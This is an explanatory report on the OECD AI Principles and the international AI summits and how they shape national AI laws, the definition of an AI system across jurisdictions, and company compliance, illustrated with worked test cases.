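# How AI Summits and the OECD AI Principles Shape National Rules and Company Compliance

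## The OECD principles and the AI summits: background

Two sets of international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) recur in national laws, regulators' guidance and company policies. The older is the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024. The other comes from a series of AI summits, held since November 2023, at which governments have issued joint declarations and leading AI companies have made public promises about safety. Almost none of these commitments are legally binding. No court will hear a complaint that a government ignored the OECD principles, and companies are legally required to follow them only where a statute or contract separately requires the same conduct.

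### The OECD and its Recommendation on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body in which the governments of 38 countries compare policies, gather statistics and agree on common standards. Most of its members are rich democracies, including the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and the European Union also takes part in its work. China, India and Russia are not members. The OECD has no authority over companies. It produces research and agreed texts for governments, including around 460 legal instruments since 1961.

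The OECD's work on AI began with a forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to convene an expert group to work out what principles might encourage people to trust and adopt AI. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.

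The OECD's list of participants indicates who had a say. Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee that had set it up. About twenty member governments sent people, as did three non-members, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft and IBM had seats through the OECD's business advisory body, and trade unions through their own advisory body. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind came as invited experts. Companies to which the principles now apply therefore helped shape them, as did academics and a privacy campaigner.

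The committee turned the group's work into a draft and approved it in mid-March 2019. The OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted it at a meeting of ministers on 22 May, about eight months after the experts first met. Treaties commonly take years. The OECD's 36 members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD, bringing its membership to 38. A government that has formally accepted the Recommendation, whether or not it is an OECD member, is called an Adherent.

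The Recommendation contains five principles for those who build or run AI systems and five recommendations on government policy. The Council changed the Recommendation's definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised other parts in May 2024. Both changes were partly a response to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

Within three weeks of the principles' adoption, the trade and digital ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019. They annexed "G20 AI Principles", drawn from the OECD Recommendation and expressly non-binding, to their joint statement (G20, 2019). The five principles have nearly the same headings as the OECD's, but the part on government policy is weaker. The OECD Council had recommended that Adherents implement it, whereas the G20 ministers offered only "guidance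 for consideration by policy makers". G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later that month, and they reaffirmed them in South Africa on 22 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. China has therefore endorsed the G20 version without adhering to the OECD original.

### Soft law and binding law

Soft law consists of agreed norms that are not legally binding but carry political or practical weight. Binding law creates duties that a court or another authority can enforce. A treaty is binding law between states. Governments negotiate and ratify it, and each then has a duty to the others under international law to carry it out.

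The OECD produces both binding and non-binding legal instruments. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and governments can conclude international agreements through the OECD that bind the parties. The Council adopted the AI principles as a Recommendation, which is non-binding, so no parliament had to ratify it and no state can bring a claim under it. The OECD describes its Recommendations as political commitments and expects Adherents to do their best to carry them out.

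The difference between soft and binding rules is easiest to see where both cover the same conduct. Under one of the OECD principles, which are soft law, people should know when they are interacting with an AI system. California's Bot Disclosure Act of 2018 is binding law on the same subject. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, cites it as an American state law that requires automated agents to identify themselves to people online. A company that breaches the Act can face legal action in California, but one that conceals its chatbot where no such statute exists has gone against an international norm and may face no further consequences. The Act is also older than the OECD principle, so similarity between a national law and an international text does not prove that lawmakers took one from the other.

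Governments have practical reasons to use soft law for AI. They can agree on it quickly and revise it when the technology changes, as the OECD Council did twice in six months. States that would refuse a treaty will also often sign a declaration. The drawback of soft law is that nobody can enforce it.

### The summits

A House of Lords committee suggested in 2018 that the United Kingdom should host a global summit on AI in London by the end of 2019. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the meeting eventually took place at Bletchley Park in 2023. Three more summits have followed, and Switzerland is preparing a fifth.

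| Date | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France |
| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | India |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Switzerland |

The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

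The AI summit series has no charter, permanent secretariat, fixed membership or settled procedure for choosing the next host. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the annual United Nations climate conferences, which are organised by a secretariat that governments had first established by treaty. The AI summits began before any such institution existed, and governments have yet to build one.

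Each host therefore chooses whom to invite and sets the agenda. The British government invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park, while the French government expected more than 90 countries in Paris. The agenda has changed with the host's interests. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* describes the emphasis as existential risk at Bletchley Park, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of shaping the event. A Swiss ministry leads the preparations, and the Swiss Federal Council estimates the cost of the main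 event at about CHF 6 million.

Observers disagree about how established the summit series is. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the series as the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance and as increasingly structured. The calendar is more structured, since hosts are now known years ahead, but the claim is harder to accept for the series' organisation. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update of the earlier memo, found that the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, and that this limited its long-term effect on policy.

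In the 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues argued that the summits' loose structure helped secure high-level political commitment, because a host government works hard for an event it can shape to its own priorities. As a compromise, they proposed a small core team that would stay in place from one summit to the next, while each host kept control of its own results. For companies, the present arrangement means that a subject can dominate one summit and fade at the next, and that no permanent office tracks who promised what.

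Two other meetings are easy to confuse with the summits. In July 2026, the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the Geneva conference centre that will host the 2027 summit. The forum is based on a General Assembly resolution and is open to all 193 UN member states, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* explains. In July 2024, India hosted a meeting in New Delhi of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that has since merged its work with the OECD's. The 2026 summit was also held in New Delhi, and both meetings ended with a "New Delhi Declaration".

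### Two senses of compliance

Writers on these agreements use "compliance" in two senses. In one sense, a government or firm complies when it keeps a promise. At the Seoul summit, for example, AI companies promised to present their frameworks for managing risk by the Paris summit, and those that did so complied. The OECD committee on digital policy has to report to the Council on how Adherents are carrying out the Recommendation, but the summits have no equivalent reporting requirement. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, found no framework for tracking progress from one summit to the next and warned that the commitments could become "performative".

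In the other sense, a firm complies when it obeys the law of the countries where it does business. A regulator or court ultimately decides whether it has done so, and the firm may face a penalty if it has not. Most companies have this sense in mind when they set up a compliance programme, which consists of the policies, staff, controls and records a firm uses to meet its legal duties. These programmes often cover public commitments too.

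A firm can comply in one sense and not the other. It might publish the risk framework it promised and still break data-protection law, or drop the promise and remain within the law of a country where no statute requires such a framework.

Under the OECD Recommendation, governments should review and adapt their regulatory frameworks for AI "as appropriate", which lets them choose the method. France and the United Kingdom both accepted the principles in 2019. France now applies the EU's AI Act, a detailed statute, while successive British governments have relied mainly on existing regulators and laws. Each country can fairly claim to have kept its commitment, but a firm that operates in both has different legal duties in each.

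### How a non-binding text reaches a firm

A non-binding international text can still change what a firm has to do, most directly when a legislature adopts its wording or ideas in a statute. The EU did this when it based the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's. The firm's legal duty then comes from the statute, even if the wording originated elsewhere.

Guidance is less forceful but quicker to issue. Regulators and ministries use it to explain how they will apply existing law or what they regard as good practice. Ritchie and colleagues report that British government documents drew on the OECD principles for several years, and they cite a 2023 framework on automated decision-making as an example. That framework is for public bodies, so private firms will mostly encounter it as suppliers to government. Guidance matters particularly in the United Kingdom because ministers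 asked regulators in a 2022 policy paper to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens on AI developers and users.

Technical standards are detailed specifications for building, testing or managing a product, published by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They are voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires them. In the Recommendation, the OECD Council urges governments to promote global standards for trustworthy AI. The chair of ISO's AI committee contributed to the OECD expert group's subgroups, and a managing director of IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, was a full member of the group. This is evidence of contact between the drafters, but it does not show how much the OECD's thinking influenced any particular standard.

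Buyers often write non-binding principles into their contracts, which makes the principles enforceable. A bank or hospital that wants to follow the OECD principles can require its AI supplier to follow them too, and the supplier is then bound by contract law to do so. Since 2024, the OECD Recommendation has encouraged this kind of co-operation along the supply chain, including with providers of data, models and other resources. A contract can bind a small firm that has never sent anyone to a summit, or one whose government has not adhered to the principles.

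Finally, a firm can commit itself publicly. The OECD Council addresses its principles to "all AI actors" as well as to governments, so a company can adopt them without waiting for a law. At the Seoul summit, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges about the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Such a pledge is only a promise at first, but customers, investors and regulators can quote it back to the company.

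A text may follow several of these routes in turn. Velasco and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits. The code is voluntary, but AI developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that made a commitment at the 2024 Seoul summit may therefore find much the same commitment in the code it now uses to show EU regulators that it complies.

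## Adherence: what governments accept under the OECD principles

A government that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI makes a political promise to do its best to put ten principles into practice, but it does not have to pass any particular law.

### Legal status

An OECD Decision would have been a stronger commitment because Decisions are binding. They also set out specific rights and obligations and may contain monitoring mechanisms, according to the OECD's description of its legal instruments.

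The Recommendation uses mostly mild verbs. The Council "recommends" that Adherents promote and implement the principles, "calls on" those who build or run AI systems to do the same, and "invites" other governments to join. It "instructs" only its own Digital Policy Committee, which is the one body in the text required to follow the Council's instructions.

The OECD has no sanctions for any of its instruments, even binding Decisions, and relies on peer pressure, according to Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023). Governments feel that pressure when the OECD compares their performance and publishes the results.

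### Who has adhered

All 38 OECD members are Adherents. The OECD (2024) *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* lists eight other countries that had joined them by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. An OECD press release from May 2024 gave a total of 47, including the European Union. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) counted it among ten Adherents from outside the OECD. That makes 48, although some publications, such as ITU's 2025 report, give 47.

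A country can have detailed, binding AI rules without being an Adherent in its own right. Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus come under the AI Act as EU members, but they were absent when the first governments signed, as Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) noted, and they had not joined individually by December 2023.

The list of Adherents also differs from the membership of the Global Partnership on AI, which now works jointly with the OECD. India, Serbia and Senegal belong to the partnership, according to the OECD, but are not Adherents. Saudi Arabia accepted the Recommendation before joining the partnership in February 2026. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI* links the kingdom's decision to join the partnership to its wish to shape international standards and attract investment. Similar motives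 probably led it to accept the Recommendation.

### The ten principles

The first five principles are mainly for "AI actors", the OECD's term for those who play an active role in the life of an AI system, from design and data collection to operation and retirement. A bank or tax authority that buys and uses a credit-scoring system is an AI actor. "Stakeholders" is a wider term that also covers the people a system affects. The other five principles are recommendations to governments.

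| Principle | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | All stakeholders | Pursue benefits for people and the planet, such as reducing inequality and protecting nature |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | AI actors | Respect rights such as privacy, equality and labour rights, and provide safeguards such as human oversight |
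| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors | Make people aware that they are dealing with AI, explain systems and their outputs, and help people challenge outputs that harm them |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Not specified | Keep systems safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and have the means to override or retire them |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | Answer for how systems work, keep them traceable and manage risks in every phase |
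| 2.1 Research and development | Governments | Consider long-term public investment and encourage private investment, including in open-source tools and open datasets |
| 2.2 Inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem | Governments | Foster access to data, computing power and other infrastructure |
| 2.3 Interoperable governance and policy environment | Governments | Review and adapt rules, consider controlled testing and co-operate with other jurisdictions |
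| 2.4 Human capacity and the labour market | Governments | Equip people with skills, support displaced workers and promote responsible use of AI at work |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Governments | Share knowledge, promote global technical standards and develop comparable indicators |

In Principle 1.4, the Council wrote that systems "should be robust, secure and safe" and that mechanisms "should be in place", but it did not specify who should ensure either. In practice, that depends on the system. For example, only the developer of a diagnostic model may be able to repair it, while the hospital that uses it can switch it off. Principle 1.5 partly fills the gap by making AI actors accountable for respecting the other principles according to their roles.

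The recommendations to governments also differ in strength. Under 2.1, governments "should consider" long-term public investment, so a government that considered it and decided against it would still have followed the recommendation. Under the firmer wording of 2.4, governments "should take steps" to ensure a fair transition for workers, through measures such as training and support for people who lose their jobs.

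### What the qualifiers mean

Most of the principles include a qualifying phrase. "As appropriate" lets whoever has to act decide what is needed, so a government that reviews its AI laws and finds them adequate has followed the recommendation to review and adapt them. "Appropriate to the context" allows the effort to vary with the stakes, so a bank that refuses someone a mortgage should explain its decision more fully than a streaming service that suggests a film.

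"Consistent with the state of the art" is harder to define. Menaf, in *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, takes it to mean using the most advanced and recent methods available at the time. On that reading, the expectation rises as methods improve, even if the Council doesn't amend the text. But if no reliable method exists for tracing why a large language model produced a particular sentence, the phrase also lets its developer give a partial explanation and still claim to follow the principle.

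Other qualifiers concern capacity. AI actors should manage risks according to "their roles, the context, and their ability to act", so a small shop using a chatbot has less to do than the company that trained the underlying model. Nobody at the OECD decides whether an actor has interpreted these phrases too generously.

### Provisions that lawmakers and firms can use

Four of the provisions are specific enough for a legislator to turn into a rule or a firm into a procedure.

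Under principle 1.3, AI actors should give people adversely affected by an AI system the information they need to challenge its output. A firm could send each rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, the data behind it and the name of someone who can reconsider it. Some countries already have laws to this effect. The OECD's 2024 report cites Norway's Public Administration Act, which requires public bodies to explain decisions about individuals so that those people can complain or appeal. It also cites a Canadian directive on automated decision-making in federal institutions.

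Under the safety provision in 1.4, people should be able to safely override, repair or decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. For a company, this means deciding beforehand who has the authority to stop a system, what evidence would justify stopping it, and how work will continue without it. A hospital, for example, cannot safely decommission its scheduling software if it cannot run its wards without it.

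Under Principle 1.5, AI actors should ensure traceability by keeping enough information about datasets, processes and decisions to analyse an output later and answer questions about it. They should also manage risks continuously, in every phase of a system's life. These risks include harmful bias and threats to safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property. Canada has made part of this mandatory for its federal institutions, which must publish an assessment of an automated decision system's impact before they launch it.

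Under Principle 2.3, governments should co-operate across borders to promote "interoperable" governance, which the OECD explains as compatible frameworks that can address common problems. Countries do not need identical laws for this. A legislator could use internationally agreed terms, or accept documents that a firm has already prepared for another country's regulator. Governments should also consider controlled environments for testing AI. For example, Norway's data protection authority opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020, where firms can test products under its supervision.

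### The May 2024 revision

Unlike the 2023 update to the definition, the May 2024 revision changed the principles themselves. It followed a review in which the OECD's digital policy committee examined each principle and sent governments a questionnaire.

Much of the new text concerned generative AI. The committee worried that people would use increasingly realistic synthetic content to spread falsehoods, so the Council added misinformation and disinformation to principle 1.2 and the protection of "information integrity" to 1.4. It also extended safeguards to uses outside a system's intended purpose and to misuse, intentional or not. The Council added intellectual property to the list of risks because developers had trained generative models on unlicensed material.

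The OECD principles' wording on overriding and decommissioning systems came partly from the summits. The OECD tied the proposal to discussions of humans losing control of AI, a key topic at Bletchley Park six months earlier.

The committee also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to accountability, because it concluded that they applied to all the principles. The Council added "responsible business conduct" there too, including co-operation with suppliers and users. In 2026, the OECD explained what that means for firms in its guidance on due diligence. The new wording on interoperability responded to the growing number of national AI policies, and the reference to environmental sustainability reflected increased concern about it since 2019.

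The OECD's 2024 changes to the transparency principle altered its substance, although the OECD presented them as clarifications. Under the 2019 version, people could challenge an outcome on the basis of plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 version covers more kinds of information, including the sources of a system's data and the system's capabilities and limitations, but AI actors need to provide the plain explanation only "where feasible and useful". A separate clause on information for challenging an output does not contain that phrase. A firm can therefore argue that a full explanation of its system is not feasible, but it would find it harder to use that argument to withhold everything an affected person needs to object.

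### Reporting to the Council

The only formal follow-up is a periodic report from the digital policy committee to the OECD Council. The first came in April 2024, just before the revision. The next is due by May 2029, within five years of the revision. After that, the committee has to report at least every ten years, which is long enough for a country to adhere, change governments twice and adopt an entirely different AI policy between reports.

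The committee relies heavily on what governments tell it. Twice a year, the OECD invites national contact points to list their AI policies in a survey. By January 2024, the resulting database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 initiatives from Adherents and the EU. The questionnaire for the 2024 review had a limited response, with 17 replies to a question about the opportunities of generative AI.

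The OECD found that "evidence indicates progress" on each of the ten principles. It gave many examples of good practice and named no Adherent that had fallen short on any principle. The examples show that governments have been active in producing strategies and guidelines, but they do not show whether AI systems now treat anyone better.

Some Adherents asked the OECD for better monitoring, including benchmarks. The OECD (2026) has since published *The OECD.AI Index*, which combines indicators to track progress in implementing the Recommendation. The index focuses on the five recommendations to governments, so it shows a country's research funding or skills policy better than it shows how the country's agencies and companies treat people. A low score carries no penalty, and the Recommendation has no complaints procedure or provision for expelling an Adherent.

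### Two hard cases

An Adherent does not breach its commitments by passing no law on AI. The Council recognised in the Recommendation's preamble that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, human rights and competition already apply to AI, and it left governments to decide whether they need new ones. Israel and the United Kingdom have both relied on non-binding principles that existing regulators apply in their own sectors, and the OECD cites both countries as examples of implementation. A government that never reviewed its laws would fall short of its commitment to make an effort, but other governments could do little more than criticise it.

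In the second hypothetical case, a welfare agency in an Adherent country uses an AI system to identify suspected fraud and stops people's payments based on its scores. The agency gives no reasons, and nobody can contest a score. The agency is an AI actor because it operates the system, and its conduct is contrary to principle 1.3. The government has also promised to promote and implement that principle, and its own agency has failed to follow it.

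The phrase "appropriate to the context" may let the agency withhold the details of its scoring, since fraudsters could exploit them, but it hardly justifies refusing to tell a claimant which facts about them the agency relied on. The agency could also point out that principle 1.3 asks AI actors only to provide information and does not mention an appeals body, but information cannot enable anyone to challenge a decision if no one will hear the challenge.

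The government has therefore acted against its political commitment, but the claimant cannot enforce the Recommendation in court or complain to the OECD under it. Any remedy must come from national or EU law. In Norway, the claimant could invoke the Public Administration Act's duty to give reasons. Where no such law exists, the same treatment might be legal.

### Are the principles too abstract to matter?

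Critics can argue that principles this general constrain no one. Governments with a detailed AI statute and governments with none both count as implementing them, and it is hard to imagine a national AI strategy that would contradict a call for inclusive growth and well-being. Some Adherents have complained more mildly, telling the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such high-level principles into practical measures. Several thought the principles needed regulation alongside them. The problem has persisted. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo et al., 2026) reports that governments in Southeast Asia now find it harder to make principles work than to define them.

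Governments agreed on the principles because the wording was general. The Adherents include the United States, the EU, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which have very different legal systems and ideas about the role of the state. Some of them would have rejected a text that required licences for risky AI systems or banned any such system. The general wording has also lasted. The drafters wanted a standard flexible enough for a fast-changing field, and when generative AI arrived, the Council could add to the principles without rewriting them.

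This is a good explanation of why the text is general, but it does not show that the text constrains anyone. Whether it does depends on the principle. Almost any policy is compatible with the recommendation to consider investing in research. But the welfare agency's conduct plainly conflicts with the clause on challenging outputs, and an opposition politician or journalist could say so by quoting words the government accepted. How much that embarrasses the government depends on domestic politics, and the OECD can add pressure only through its comparisons and reports.

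## The shared definition of an AI system

The OECD's definition of an AI system is more precise than its principles, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have copied much of it into binding texts. It is the easiest part of the Recommendation to trace into law because anyone can compare the wordings. A statute's definition of AI determines which software the statute covers, so two companies with similar products may have different duties if only one product counts as an AI system.

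### What the definition covers

Under the OECD Council's current definition, an AI system is "machine-based", has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". The Council added that systems differ in "their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

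The term "machine-based" excludes very little. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain the similar wording in the EU's AI Act, apply it to quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute.

An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly, for example by having a system minimise a measure of error. Implicit objectives come from rules or training. In a note on the definition, the OECD gives the example of a self-driving system that obeys traffic rules without "knowing" that their purpose is to protect lives. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly from imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. The Commission distinguishes a system's objective from its intended purpose. An AI office assistant's objective might be to answer questions accurately from a set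 of documents, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work.

Inference is the main difference between AI and other software. As the OECD uses the word, a system infers when it computes an output by running input through one or more models. For example, an image-recognition system identifies what a photograph shows from its pixels.

The kinds of output overlap. When recruitment software suggests a candidate, the suggestion is a recommendation if a manager considers it, but the Commission regards it as a decision if the employer's system acts on it automatically.

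Autonomy means some independence from people. A system can be autonomous even if someone has to type in the input, as long as it then generates the output by itself. Adaptiveness is the ability to change after release, as voice-recognition software does when it adjusts to its user's speech.

### The November 2023 revision

The 2019 definition described systems that pursued "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influenced "real or virtual environments". The Council deleted "human-defined" because objectives can be implicit and some systems can learn new ones. It added the phrase about inferring from input to stress that systems depend on their input, which can include rules as well as data and can come from people or machines.

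The word "content" clarified that the Recommendation applied to generative AI, although the OECD considers content technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. "Physical" replaced "real", partly because virtual environments are real too and partly to match other international texts.

The Council also added adaptiveness and reworded the sentence on autonomy. In 2019 it had written that AI systems operate "with varying levels of autonomy", meaning that some systems are more autonomous than others, but the phrase could also suggest that a single system's autonomy changes over time.

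The OECD also had a strategic reason for the revision, as it wanted its definition to match rules that governments were preparing, including in the European Union and Japan. Its digital policy committee approved the new text on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it on 8 November, without waiting for the full review of the principles. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported at the time that the OECD expected the EU to use the definition, and EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December. The OECD was therefore adapting its text to planned laws as well as offering lawmakers a model.

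### The European versions

In Article 3(1) of the AI Act, EU legislators kept most of the OECD's wording but moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main test. An AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase the OECD had just dropped, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". "May" makes adaptiveness optional, but the Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition, so the Act doesn't cover a machine that people control entirely by hand. Under the OECD's text, one could argue that a system with almost no autonomy still qualifies. The difference will rarely matter, because software that can infer how to produce an output nearly always has some autonomy.

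The legislators explained their choice in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI" to support legal certainty and international convergence. The recital does not name the OECD, but in its 2024 report the OECD counted the Act as having adopted the updated definition.

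Recital 12 also contains an exclusion missing from the OECD definition. The Act should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Much ordinary business software fits that description.

The clearest evidence of borrowing comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, which adopted an AI treaty in May 2024. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) acknowledges that the drafters took the treaty's definition from the OECD's November 2023 text because they valued the quality of the OECD's work and wanted governments to use the same terms. The commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the treaty as covering outputs that "may influence" environments, where the OECD has "can influence", but this difference is unlikely to change any result.

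Under the explanatory report, countries that join the treaty can specify the definition further in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". The EU has signed the treaty, and the Commission has since read the AI Act's definition narrowly enough to exclude some software that uses machine learning. A critic could argue that this reading limits the scope of the shared definition. The argument would be weak for a weather model but stronger for a credit-scoring model, because the treaty concerns systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

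### Korea and three American states

Lawmakers less involved in drafting the OECD definition have changed its wording more freely. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, mixes the OECD's old and new definitions (see CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* uses an OECD-style definition, and *California (2024) AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024) uses a shortened one. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the AI-system test altogether.

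| Text | Autonomy and adaptiveness | Outputs mentioned | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, since 2023 | Systems vary in both | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | None |
| EU AI Act | Autonomy necessary, adaptiveness optional | Same as the OECD | Recital excludes rules written solely by people |
| Korea, as passed in 2025 | "Various levels" of both | Same, without content | Separate definition of AI refers to human intellectual abilities |
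| Texas | Neither | Same as the OECD | Covers "any" explicit or implicit objective |
| California, AB 2885 | Autonomy only | None | "Engineered or machine-based" |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Neither | Predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores | Must process personal data; need not infer |

Korea's definition requires an AI system to infer results "for a given objective" and affect the "real and virtual environment". These phrases resemble the 2019 OECD text, while inference and adaptability resemble the 2023 one. The Korean definition omits the word "content", but this probably makes little difference because it lists outputs only as examples. Korea's separate definition of AI could matter more. It refers to the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning and judgement, so a firm could argue that a simple statistical tool infers a result without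 imitating any of them. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists two later acts amending the statute, so firms need to check the current wording.

The Texas definition changed considerably between the bill's introduction and its final version. The original definition covered only machine learning and related technologies that train statistical models on data. It would have excluded software that reasons from knowledge encoded by experts, without any training data, but such software could meet the final definition. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the final wording as consistent with Colorado's 2024 AI Act, so Texas legislators may have found the OECD's language in that statute.

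California's AB 2885 defines AI as a system "that varies in its level of autonomy". Read literally, this would exclude a system whose autonomy never changes, a misreading the OECD tried to prevent in 2023. A court would probably avoid that result, but this small edit to the definition could still give a defendant an argument. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses the same wording to define an AI "model", the trained component inside a product, rather than a system.

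Californian companies also have to deal with an older federal definition, which the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* presents alongside the state's own. The federal definition still refers to "real and virtual environments" and describes systems that turn what they perceive into models.

Colorado's governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, repealing the 2024 Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. It covers "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make or assist a decision about an individual. Its duties apply when the output materially influences a decision in areas such as employment,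 housing, lending, insurance or health care. The law's scope therefore depends on how people use software and no longer on whether the software counts as AI.

### The Commission's narrower reading

The Commission published the final version of its guidelines in July 2025. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The OECD (2024) had already published an explanatory memorandum on what counts as an AI system under the Recommendation. The Commission cites the memorandum for its distinction between the phase in which developers build a system and the phase in which people use it.

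The Commission and the OECD place inference in different phases. For the OECD, a system infers while it is running, when it computes an output from new input. The Commission applies the words "infers how to generate outputs" to the building phase, when a system derives its methods from data or encoded knowledge. Two programs that give identical answers could therefore have a different status in the EU. If a manager chose the cut-off score in one and an algorithm learned it from past cases in the other, only the second infers in the Commission's sense.

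They also differ on simple software. The Commission excludes basic data processing, classical heuristics (practical rules for finding approximate answers), simple prediction systems and certain tools that improve mathematical optimisation. Its examples include a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules and a shop's forecast based on average daily sales. Some of the excluded systems use machine learning, such as a model that approximates cloud physics to speed up a weather forecast. The OECD's definition has no such exclusions.

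The difference in purpose partly explains this. A broad definition in a non-binding Recommendation places little burden on companies. The Commission is interpreting a statute that carries fines, so it has more reason to exclude software that few people would call AI. But its boundaries are not always clear. It treats medical expert systems as AI, and these draw conclusions from rules encoded by specialists. Yet it excludes the chess program, which also searches for an answer using knowledge that people supplied.

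### Four test cases

A spreadsheet formula that an employer uses to add up applicants' test results is not an AI system under the EU AI Act, because a person specified every step. The Commission expressly excludes standard spreadsheet software without AI features. The formula also falls outside the ordinary meaning of the OECD definition, because it doesn't infer how to generate its output.

Colorado's exclusion is narrower because it covers spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and use no machine learning. If the formula also ranked the applicants and the employer automatically rejected the bottom half, no human analysis would take place. The spreadsheet would process personal data to produce a ranking that determines who gets a job, so the employer would probably have duties under the Colorado law.

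**A hand-written credit rule.** A lender rejects anyone who earns less than a set amount or has missed a payment in the past year. Its managers wrote the rule, and the software only applies it. Recital 12 excludes this system from the EU Act, and the Council of Europe describes its own definition similarly. The OECD's text is less explicit, and its note counts rules among the inputs to an AI system, but software that applies one fixed rule hardly infers how to reach its answer. The result could change if the lender encoded the knowledge of many loan officers and used an inference engine to combine it, because the Commission treats such expert systems as AI.

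The simple rule is covered in Colorado because the statute requires only computation. From 2027, the lender would have to tell applicants that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of a rejection, it would have to explain the technology's role in plain language. Applicants could ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

**A regression fitted to data.** The lender replaces its rule with a logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of default from factors such as income and debt. The method calculates each factor's weight from thousands of past loans. Under the OECD's account of inference, the regression is an AI system because it runs each applicant's details through a model to produce a prediction. It probably meets the Texas definition too.

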